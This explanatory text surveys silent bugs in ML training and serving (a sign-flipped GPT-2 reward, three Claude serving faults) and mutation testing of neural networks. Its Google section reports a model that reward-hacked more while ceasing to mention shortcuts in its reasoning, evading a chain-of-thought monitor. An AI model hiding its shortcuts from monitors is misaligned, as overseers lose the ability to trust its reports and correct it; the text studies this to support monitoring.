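*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an error that made a language model produce what people liked least. The OpenAI team was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Paid workers read four continuations of a passage and picked the best. A second model learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation a number r, the reward. The team then trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward.

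Training on r alone produces nonsense, such as the same cheerful word several times in a row. The team therefore subtracted a penalty and trained the model to maximise

R = r − β ln(π / ρ),

where π is the probability that the new model gives a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large for text that the original model would almost never have written, which keeps the new model close to ordinary language.

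The error came from a refactor, a reorganisation of code that is not supposed to change what the code does. It reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R would give −r + β ln(π / ρ), which pays the model for leaving ordinary language, and the result would be gibberish that anyone would recognise as a fault. But the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals of the penalty apparently cancelled out, so the model maximised

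−r − β ln(π / ρ).

Ziegler and colleagues note that under the correct objective, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β). Under the reversed objective, the probability is proportional to ρ·e^(−r/β). The table applies both formulas to invented numbers, with β = 0.5.

| Continuation | Original probability | Reward r | After correct training | After reversed training |
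|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 1 | 76% | 1% |
| Neutral | 69.9% | 0 | 24% | 19% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −4 | 0% | 80% |
| Gibberish | 0.0000001% | −4 | 0% | 0% |

People dislike gibberish and explicit text equally, but the penalty still rules out gibberish because the original model almost never wrote any. Explicit text is rare but fluent, so the reversed reward can make it common.

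The real model behaved much like this. Workers were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it started from was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The error lasted for one training run, and the researchers, who were asleep at the time, noticed it only when the run had finished. Nothing in the program would have stopped the run, because training was succeeding by the measure in the code. A chart of the reversed reward would have risen just as a chart of the correct reward does.

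People's ratings could have revealed the problem earlier. In some of the team's runs, workers compared the current model's text with the original model's throughout training, to track progress. A model trained on a reversed reward would lose nearly all of these comparisons, and a simple rule could halt training after, say, 90 losses in 100. Ziegler and colleagues suggest instead letting anyone who rates the text stop the run, much as the Andon cord on Toyota's assembly lines lets an employee stop production.

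The paper does not report that OpenAI built one. The team did plan to stop collecting ratings while training both models, partly because a bug in any of these tasks would break the whole process. It preferred to collect ratings in batches between training runs, which would also let people look at the output before the next run.

### Three errors in the software that served Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain of worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. At first, the company could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent, and found three separate errors, all in serving the models rather than in training them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them.

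| Error | Effect | Models | Began | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September; on all platforms by 18 September |
| Misconfiguration | Stray characters and broken code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | The most probable word disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

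The routing error sent short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, greatly increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic does not explain why the servers handled short requests badly.

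About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can reach a large share of users. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going astray, the chance that at least one of n requests does so is

1 − 0.992ⁿ,

which reaches 30% at 45 requests. In fact the requests were not independent. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had handled the first. Some users therefore had a whole series of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms were largely spared: misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

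The misconfiguration affected servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. An optimisation meant to improve speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programs could contain obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to the company's deployment process. The check detects only a narrow range of errors, but it can detect them without knowing the right answer.

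### How a workaround hid the compiler fault

The compiler fault had the longest history. Claude writes one token at a time. To choose each token, the program computes a probability for every possible one and picks at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the program should always take the most probable token. To avoid nonsense, the program also keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest.

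In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that on TPUs the program occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround for that case. They did not trace the problem to number formats until August 2025. The program computed Claude's probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler could convert some steps to a more precise 32-bit format to save time. When it did, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable identified different ones.

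This can remove the best candidate, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010. One step finds this maximum in 32 bits and sets it as the minimum probability for keeping a token. The next step has the token's probability in 16 bits, where the nearest available number is about 0.4004. Since 0.4004 is less than 0.4010, this step removes the most probable token.

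In late August, the engineers deployed new code that removed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding another fault. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. But after compilation, it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, and could drop the most probable token.

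The fault did the most harm when one word was much more likely than the rest, which is where Claude would otherwise have been most reliable. Suppose the next word after "The capital of France is" has these probabilities: "Paris" 95%, "a" 2%, "located" 1%, and everything else 2%. If "Paris" disappears, the remaining 5% is scaled up to 100%, and "a" now has a 40% chance. If ten words could continue a sentence equally well, losing one makes little difference.

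The fault was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result depended on which operations came before or after and on whether debugging tools were on, so investigating the fault could make it disappear. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5. It removed the new code from Opus 3 after user reports consistent with the fault, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the problem there.

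The company then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which turned out to be much faster than it had once been, and moved some other steps to 32-bit precision. It accepted a small loss of efficiency and worked with the compiler's developers on the underlying fault.

The engineers found a cause that fully explained the symptom, so they removed a workaround that no longer seemed necessary. The mistake was understandable, because the workaround had also been suppressing the effects of a second cause, and finding the first gave no hint of it. Comparing approximate with exact results across many batch sizes, with the workaround switched off, might have revealed the second cause.

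### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage

Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases the change to a small group of users. None of this caught the errors in time, which Anthropic attributes partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. If the model writes a wrong word early in a response and then corrects itself, a benchmark that scores only the final answer records a success, even though a user reading the whole response sees the mistake.

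Another reason is noise. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points.

A score on a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 points from chance alone. Each run would need about 280,000 questions for a drop of 0.16 points to be twice the standard error of the difference between two runs. In the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, the drop would be 3.2 points. A benchmark of 1,000 questions might well reveal that, but only if the questions passed through the faulty routing at the time. A benchmark that bypasses the routing would miss the error, just as a held-out test misses errors in serving code it never uses. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations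 continuously on its live systems to catch errors of this kind.

The errors also made one another harder to diagnose, because they overlapped in time and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The complaints therefore looked like random deterioration with no single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Privacy rules slowed the search further by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't read the faulty answers.

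Besides the continuous evaluations, Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also acknowledged that it needs reports from users, who had noticed the problems before its own tests detected them. Anthropic reported how many requests the routing error affected but not how much worse the answers were, so the total harm is unclear.

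### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another program read it, to check for cheating. A common form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write code that passes the tests and does nothing else.

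In one Google training run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The results suggest that the model mostly learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

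These percentages measure different things, so counts are easier to compare. Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise in telltale features means 26% more shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Taken without mention | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |

On these assumptions, the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled, while the number of openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell much more, possibly because the model's output still mentioned many shortcuts but in fewer or vaguer terms. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse.

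Google compared this run with a similar one in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to write about shortcuts less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts themselves, since models can also learn to take more of them in ordinary training. Both conclusions rest on a small run that was not part of any model Google released.

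The error lasted for that run. An ordinary check on the model's reasoning was poorly suited to catching it, because the error changed the text the check would read. Google found the effect by analysing the solutions separately from the reasoning. Its policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

OpenAI has made a similar mistake with less visible consequences. It accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern its reviewer would otherwise have had about the incident.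 So penalising or grading a model's reasoning need not make it useless for monitoring. The effect probably depends heavily on how strong the pressure is and how long it lasts.

### Accuracy, behaviour and repairs

Of the four errors, only AXA Rosenberg's clearly showed up in a measure of performance, and that measure was too noisy to identify the cause. Clients could see that they had lost money, but losses also occur when the code is correct.

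The other errors showed mainly in behaviour. Anyone reading the output of OpenAI's reversed run would have known at once that something was wrong, but nobody with the power to stop training was reading it. Claude's stray characters were just as obvious to the users who received them, but its benchmark scores showed little sign of the error. At Google, someone who read only the model's reasoning would have been misled about its behaviour. The error became visible when researchers compared what the model wrote with what it did.

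The compiler fault in Claude is the only clear case of a repair causing trouble. The correct fix for the number formats removed a workaround that had hidden the fault. Google's penalty was also meant as a remedy, in this case for shortcuts, but was accidentally applied to the wrong text. Several of the other errors came from changes that nobody expected to affect a model's output. OpenAI's sign was reversed when code was reorganised, and a routine load-balancing change made Claude's routing error far more common. A team that reruns its full tests only after changing the model itself would have skipped them in both cases.

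These cases cannot be used to estimate how often repairs go wrong or how long a typical error lasts, because each became public for a particular reason. A regulator investigated AXA Rosenberg, OpenAI's researchers found their bug remarkable enough to describe in a paper, Anthropic's users had complained for weeks, and Google's run supported a policy that the company wanted to explain. Organisations rarely publish accounts of dull errors, and they cannot report errors that nobody has noticed. It is also unknown how many changes these organisations made without incident. Estimating a rate would require a sample of pipelines chosen without regard to whether anything had gone wrong, and a way to find errors that their owners had missed.

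## Testing with deliberately inserted errors

A team can measure how well its tests detect errors by deliberately inserting errors into its own code, since it cannot count the real ones it has missed. Software engineers have worked on this idea, called mutation testing, since the 1970s. A mutant is a copy of a program or model with one inserted error. A test kills the mutant if its result differs between the copy and the original. The surviving mutants show the team which mistakes its tests might also miss in practice.

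### Mutants of ordinary code

CHARTwatch's rescaling code makes a simple example. Suppose it pulls any temperature outside the range from 34.8 to 38.3 °C back to the nearest limit and then computes (t − 34.8) / 3.5, where t is the temperature. The team's only test checks that 36.9 °C becomes 0.6. The original code passes, so the team inserts one error at a time and runs the test on each copy:

| Inserted error | Result for 36.9 °C | Killed? |
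|---|---|---|
| The minus sign becomes a plus | 20.5 | Yes |
| The code no longer applies the upper limit | 0.6 | No |
| The upper limit applies to readings "of 38.3 or more" instead of "above 38.3" | 0.6 | No |

The mutant without an upper limit shows a gap in the tests. The team can close it by adding a test with the impossible reading of 6,932 °C, which the original turns into 1 and the mutant into 1,971. No test can kill the last mutant, because replacing a reading of exactly 38.3 with 38.3 changes nothing. Engineers call such a mutant equivalent and leave it out of the mutation score, the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill. Here the new test raises the score from 50% to 100%. No general method can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people often have to judge whether a surviving mutant is equivalent.

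### Mutants of a learned model

For a learned model, the tests are usually labelled cases, and the aim is to find out whether those cases would reveal that something had gone wrong in training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, adapted the procedure to neural networks:

1. Train the original model and keep the test cases it gets right.
2. Insert one error into the training data or code and train again, or alter the trained model directly.
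3. Run the mutant on the same cases.
4. Count how often its answers differ from the original's.

These are some of the errors that DeepMutation and later tools insert:

| Stage | Inserted error | Comparable real mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Give some training records the wrong label | Careless labelling |
| Before training | Delete a layer from the network's code | A missing line |
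| Before training | Lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters | A badly chosen setting |
| After training | Add random noise to some weights, the parameters that connect a network's units | None obvious |
| After training | Block the output of some units | None obvious |

If one mistake were enough to kill a mutant, a large test set would kill nearly every mutant. Ma and colleagues' DeepMutation score therefore counts the categories in which each mutant makes a mistake. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a test set of four handwritten digits, containing two 3s, a 5 and a 7. One mutant misreads a 3 and the 5, and another misreads all four. The test set kills both mutants, so the simple score is 100%. But the mistakes cover only 2 + 3 of the 2 × 10 combinations of mutant and digit, so the DeepMutation score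 is 25%.

To check their score, Ma and colleagues compared test sets of equal size. Test sets spread evenly over all categories scored higher than those drawn mostly from one. This is a weak check, since a score that counts categories is bound to be lower for a one-sided test set. However, the mutants also got a larger share of the evenly spread cases wrong, and that measure does not count categories.

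Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, designed their errors to imitate human mistakes, which Ma and colleagues had not intended to do. They reviewed the bug reports and interviews behind three studies of real errors, including the classification Humbatova and Jahangirova had helped develop. They discarded errors that crash the program, since any test would detect those. This left 35 kinds of error, of which their tool, DeepCrime, can insert 24.

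DeepCrime always inserts the error before training. If the size of an error is adjustable, the tool searches for the smallest size that the tests can detect. For example, it first deletes 99% of the training data. If the tests detect this, it tries about half, and it keeps halving the range until it has found the smallest detectable deletion to within about 5 percentage points.

### Why one comparison is not enough

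An original and a mutant can disagree on a case merely because they started from different random seeds. DeepCrime therefore trains both several times and compares them in pairs. The killing probability of a test input x is

p(x) = (pairs in which the original is right and the mutant is wrong) / (all pairs).

Suppose a team trains ten originals and ten mutants. All ten originals classify a photograph correctly, but seven mutants get it wrong, so the photograph's killing probability is 7/10 = 0.7. If the team had trained only one of these mutants, it would have had a 30% chance of seeing no difference. Even ten pairs give only a rough estimate, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.87 by the method DeepCrime uses.

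The killing probability can be above zero even when nothing is wrong with the mutant. Suppose the original design gets another photograph right in 80% of trainings. If the team trains two copies independently without inserting an error, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

To judge a whole test set, DeepCrime by default trains 20 originals and 20 mutants and measures the accuracy of each. It counts the mutant as killed if the difference meets two conditions:

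- It is statistically significant, with p < 0.05.
- Its effect size, Cohen's d, is at least 0.5.

Cohen's d is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation between copies. If that standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points and the mutant's copies are on average 0.5 points less accurate, d is 1.25 and p is below 0.001, so the test set kills the mutant. If they are only 0.1 points less accurate, d is 0.25 and p is about 0.43, so the mutant survives. With 1,000 copies of each model, even the smaller difference would be highly significant, but the mutant would still survive because d is too small.

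Even with twenty trainings, the result still depends a good deal on chance. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 200 copies of a digit-recognition model and 200 copies of each of several mutants. They then repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 mutants and applied DeepCrime's rule.

| Training data deleted | Draws in which the rule counted the mutant as killed |
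|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 9% | 45% |
| 12% | 47% |
| 19% | 85% |
| 31% | 100% |

The 6% for unaltered models is about what a threshold of p < 0.05 should produce. The middle rows are more troublesome, because two teams that each tested the mutant with 9% of the data missing would reach opposite verdicts about half the time, even with the same code and test set. Tambon and colleagues recommend reporting how likely the test set is to kill a mutant instead of a yes or no. This seems right, because the damage from deleting data increases gradually and any cut-off will fall partway through that increase.

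### From inserted errors to real ones

If its tests kill most mutants, a team would like to conclude that they would also catch most real errors. In ordinary software, the inference depends on two premises:

- **Competent programmers:** people write code that is nearly correct, so small inserted changes resemble their mistakes.
- **Coupling:** tests that detect simple errors also detect most complicated ones.

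In ordinary software, there is fairly good evidence that tests that detect deliberately inserted errors (mutants) also tend to find real bugs, a relationship called coupling. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites studies that found this in Java programs and in code at Google.

Mutation testing assumes that inserted errors are small and resemble mistakes programmers make. Panichella and Liem (2021) point out in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that neither premise carries over easily to learned models. A training routine produces the final model by following fixed steps and would never duplicate a layer halfway through, so some alterations to a trained model imitate mistakes that nobody makes. It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Retraining on the same data can change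 the weights and the output even without an inserted error, and the effect of altering a single unit depends greatly on which unit it is.

Panichella and Liem also object to mutants with wrong training labels. They see the training data as a kind of test that the model must pass, so changing the labels alters the tests and not the program. This dispute is partly about words, and a hospital would still want to know whether its test set can detect a batch of wrong labels in the training data.

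Real errors can also occur together, but DeepCrime inserts them one at a time. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) notes that an entry in the public bug collections can contain several errors, such as a wrong loss function and a wrong activation function. Mutating the training code or data does not test for errors elsewhere, such as the routing and compiler faults that affected Claude. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, reviewed 160 papers and code repositories on AI systems, from services down to hardware, and found gaps between the failures that tools simulate and those that occur.

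### Comparing mutants with 86 real errors

Ahmed and colleagues tested the inference on real errors from four public collections. CleanML supplied 19 errors in training data, such as duplicates and missing values. DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML supplied 67 errors in training programs. The researchers paired each error with a corrected version and left out errors that only cause a crash.

They then made mutants of every corrected version. DeepCrime inserted errors before training and produced a median of 153 mutants per real error. DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation, altered the trained models, once with default settings and once with settings ranging up to the most aggressive. The team trained each model five times and calculated every test input's killing probability for both the mutant and the real error.

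Let M(x) be an input's killing probability for the mutant and F(x) its killing probability for the real error. The study uses two measures, each summed over all test inputs:

coupling = Σ min(M(x), F(x)) / Σ M(x)

similarity = Σ min(M(x), F(x)) / Σ max(M(x), F(x))

An invented test set of four inputs shows how they differ:

| Input | M(x), mutant | F(x), real error | Smaller value | Larger value |
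|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Coupling is 1.0 / 1.4 = 0.71, so inputs that expose the mutant usually expose the real error too. Similarity is only 1.0 / 2.8 = 0.36, mainly because input C exposes the real error but never the mutant.

Coupling matters more for the inference, but it can be high simply because the real error is severe. If the error makes a model get almost everything wrong, F(x) is close to 1 wherever the original model was right, so any mutant will have a coupling close to 1. Its similarity will still be low unless the mutant is equally bad.

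For each real error, the team compared the median mutant from each method. The table shows how often inserting errors before training did better than both methods of altering a trained model.

| Collection | Real errors | Ahead on coupling | Ahead on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | 86 | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |

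These counts somewhat overstate the advantage of inserting errors before training, because the researchers counted ties in that method's favour. For seven real errors, both measures were close to zero whatever the method, so some of the "wins" are probably ties at zero. But the overall advantage does not depend on ties, since it also appeared in a statistical test that accounts for the size of each difference (p < 0.001 for both measures and against both ways of altering a trained model).

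The mutants resembled the real errors only loosely. Median coupling was above 0.5 for most kinds of error inserted before training and reached about 0.6 for the best, while the best alterations to trained models reached about 0.5. Median similarity was about 0.15 to 0.25 for errors inserted before training and below 0.20 for the rest.

If a mutant has a coupling of 0.55 and a similarity of 0.20, then by the two formulas ΣF(x) is 2.3 times ΣM(x), and the mutant reproduces only 24% of the real error's detectability. Test cases that kill this mutant have a fair chance of exposing the real error, which gives the inference some support. But the mutation score would be a poor estimate of how many real errors the tests can find.

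Coupling and similarity were lower for errors in training data than for those in training programs, and similarity in CleanML never reached 0.4. A high mutation score is weaker evidence that a test set would reveal dirty data than that it would reveal errors in a training program. The networks were small, with 3 to 29 layers, and all sorted inputs into categories. The sample contains only errors that researchers could reproduce, a small minority of those reported. The study does not show how well mutants imitate errors in a large language model.

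### The cost of realistic mutants

Inserting an error before training takes a lot of computing time because every mutant needs its own training runs. Testing 153 mutants with DeepCrime's default of 20 runs each means training 3,060 models, which would take about three weeks at ten minutes per run. Ahmed and colleagues used only five runs and still needed days for some of the models they studied.

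Two studies measured how much time a team saves by altering a trained model instead:

- Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MuFF*, report that their own tool generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime, in tests on four models.
- Abbasishahkoo and colleagues timed a whole analysis on one small digit-recognition model. It took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and over 123 hours with DeepCrime, a ratio of about 150.

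The ratios come from different tools and tasks, so they do not contradict each other. Either one is large enough that many teams would base their decision on it alone.

Tools that alter a trained model choose at random which weights or units to change, so results can vary between runs. Kim and colleagues twice inverted units in the same digit-recognition model, using the same settings, and the two altered models differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points. Their own tool makes smaller changes by multiplying a random 5% of the weights by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. It searches for a small λ that still makes a detectable difference, and repeats the alteration until the average accuracy is stable.

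Kim and colleagues then removed the most difficult cases from each test set and recorded how far the mutation score fell. On average, it fell 25 percentage points further with their mutants than with DeepCrime's. So these mutants, which take little computation to make, are good for distinguishing a strong test set from a weak one. They may still have little in common with human mistakes, and the comparison with real errors did not include them.

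Mutants (deliberately altered models) that are easy to make can be useful even if they don't resemble real faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used mutation scores to predict what share of a model's faults a test set would detect, and the predictions closely matched the actual shares (R² of at least 0.94). However, they had to fit a separate curve for each model, and most of the curves were far from straight, so a raw mutation score of 80% does not mean that the tests would find 80% of the faults.

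For a small hospital model that trains in a minute, 50 realistic mutants with 20 runs each take about 17 hours, which is feasible before a release. Training a large language model from scratch 20 times for each mutant is impractical. For teams between these extremes, Ahmed and colleagues suggest inserting a limited number of errors before training, chosen from the kinds that proved most realistic, and supplementing them with alterations to weights and units. Researchers are also looking for better compromises. *TensorMutation* (2026) learns how to alter trained weights, and *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) selects mutants by their quality.

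### A tolerant model or a weak test?

Suppose a team deletes 10% of the training records, and average accuracy on the test set falls only from 90.0% to 89.9%, so the mutant survives (the tests don't detect the inserted error). The model may have learned much the same from the remaining records, or it may have become worse at a kind of case that the test set hardly contains. The team can't tell which from the score, but it needs to add test cases only if the test set is weak.

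The easiest check is to apply a more sensitive measure to the same cases. If the original gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the mutant gives it 0.60, both predictions are correct, but the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51. Ahmed and colleagues encountered two real errors of this kind. Every version of the model had perfect accuracy, and the errors showed up only in the loss.

Another check uses the training data as a yardstick. Humbatova and colleagues assume that a model reacts most strongly to damage on the cases it learned from. In an example of theirs, the training data reveal the deletion of 5% or more of the records, while the test set reveals it only from 25%. The test set's mutation score is then

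(99 − 25) / (99 − 5) = 0.79.

On this reasoning, the test set is too weak to detect deletions between 5% and 25%, and the model probably tolerates those below 5%. But a model may have memorised some of its training records. Once the team deletes those records, the retrained model can get them wrong without being any worse for new patients. The test set would then look too weak by this yardstick, even though the damage it missed does not matter in use.

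The most direct check is to search for new inputs that the originals get right and the mutants get wrong. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that does this for handwritten digits and images of eyes. It turns a digit into a set of curves, slightly moves a point on one of them, and runs the new image through several originals and mutants. It keeps the most promising images, changes them again, and favours those that differ from what it has already found. Adding the resulting images to the test sets improved their ability to detect mutants by 63% on average.

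Riccio and colleagues also left one mutant out of the search at a time to simulate an unknown error. The enlarged test sets killed the omitted mutant 82% of the time on average. Because DeepCrime had generated that mutant too, the result shows that the new inputs can detect other inserted errors, but not how well they detect real ones.

If such a search succeeds and a person confirms that the new inputs are realistic and correctly labelled, the test set was weak. If a long search finds nothing, tolerance is the better explanation, although a different search might still succeed.

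A program can slightly distort an image of a 7 and keep its label, but an invented patient record has no label to keep, because nobody knows whether that patient would have deteriorated. A hospital would therefore have to gather more real records, especially from groups that are rare in its test set, and run its already trained original and mutant models on them. It should confirm any difference between the models on further records, because the first result may be due to chance.

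Some errors will survive every search of this kind. For example, if the preparation code turns kilograms into pounds in both training and use, no patient record can kill the mutant, because training compensates for the error. A code test that checks that a weight of 80 kg comes out as 80 does kill it. Mutants can also measure the quality of such code tests, and Gwardys used them to evaluate the quick checks in torchtest2.

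## Testing code when the right output is unknown

A programmer can check that the preparation code outputs a weight of 80 kg as 80, but nobody knows what risk score the whole pipeline should give a particular patient. A test oracle is a way of knowing a program's correct output, and the lack of one is called the test oracle problem. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) reports that computer scientists have described programs without an oracle as "non-testable". These include weather forecasting programs as well as machine learning programs.

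Even correct code can produce a model that gets some labelled test cases wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the code has an error. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) point out in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* that it is also unclear how low accuracy has to be before it indicates an error in the code. Dwarakanath and colleagues observe that developers who see a wrong answer almost always blame the training data and collect more.

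Even when programmers don't know the right output, they often know something about it that they can test. They may know a property it must have, how it should change when the input changes in a certain way, or that another program should produce the same result.

### Properties that must always hold

An invariant is a property that must hold whenever the code is correct, whatever the data. In a neural network, for example, each parameter should normally receive a gradient, which measures how the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameter, so a parameter without one keeps its random starting value. A missing gradient often means that someone defined a layer and forgot to use it.

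Another invariant is that one patient's prediction should not depend on who else is in the batch, the group of records that a program processes together. To test this, a programmer can run four patients through the model, replace the first with a copy of the second, and run the batch again. If the third patient's risk moves from 0.30 to 0.34, the programmer can conclude that the code is letting one patient's data affect another's prediction, even without knowing the correct risk.

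Developers can also check the starting loss. An untrained model that sorts images into ten categories should give each category a probability of about 10%, so its cross-entropy loss should be close to −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.30. A starting loss of 8 suggests badly chosen initial parameters.

The torchtest2 library runs 18 checks of this kind on a model and a single batch, typically in about a second. To evaluate it, Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent error into working models. The fairest test covered 2,561 errors inserted into 191 models from families not used to develop the tool. An error counted as found only if the tool flagged the altered model but not the original.

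| Method | Inserted errors found | Unaltered models with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 11 of 191 |
| Monitor that watches 100 training steps for symptoms such as a loss that doesn't fall | 48% | 24 of 191 |
| Checks from the older torchtest library | 40% | 45 of 191 |
| Checking that the model can learn a single batch | 22% | 0 of 191 |

Programmers often recommend the last method, but a model that mixes up the patients in a batch can still learn the batch. The comparison probably favors torchtest2, since Gwardys wrote the tool, chose the kinds of error and set the monitor's thresholds. Only torchtest2 checks for several of these kinds of error, such as ignoring part of the input.

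### A bug in a published image model

The batch check also found a real error in GCViT, an image model in the widely used library timm. GCViT cuts each image into windows and combines each window with a summary of the whole image. For two images, A and B, with two windows each, the code assigned the summaries like this:

| Window | Correct summary | Summary the code used |
|---|---|---|
| A, first window | A | A |
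| A, second window | A | B |
| B, first window | B | A |
| B, second window | B | B |

The code listed the windows image by image but repeated the summaries in the order A, B, A, B, so some windows were paired with the wrong image's summary. Replacing one function call fixed the error. Gwardys compared the model's outputs for images processed alone and in a batch of four. With the error, the outputs differed by up to 0.010, compared with an average output size of 0.21. In a comparable model without the error, they differed by at most 0.0000001.

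If a hospital used such a model, a patient's result would depend slightly on which other patients' scans arrived at the same time. According to Gwardys, the error was not visible in loss or accuracy curves.

### Most real errors lie outside the model

Gwardys also tried torchtest2 on real errors from two public collections, with much less success. Of 28 cases from the programming forum Stack Overflow, 13 crashed the program and 6 were questions rather than errors, which left 9 silent errors for it to find. Torchtest2 flagged 3 of these and could not detect the other 6, which included a program that shuffled inputs and labels separately, so that they no longer matched.

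The second collection contained 18 silent training errors, and again only 3 were of a kind that torchtest2 could detect. Gwardys reproduced two of these, and torchtest2 gave a warning for both. The other 15 were in places such as the training loop, the compiler or the communication between processors, which a check of one model and one batch does not cover.

The 78% therefore measures how well torchtest2 finds errors inside a model, and the collections suggest that most silent errors are outside it. Even an error inside a model can satisfy every invariant. For example, a network trained on weights in pounds that the code labels as kilograms still gives every parameter a gradient and does not mix data between patients.

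### Learning invariants from correct runs

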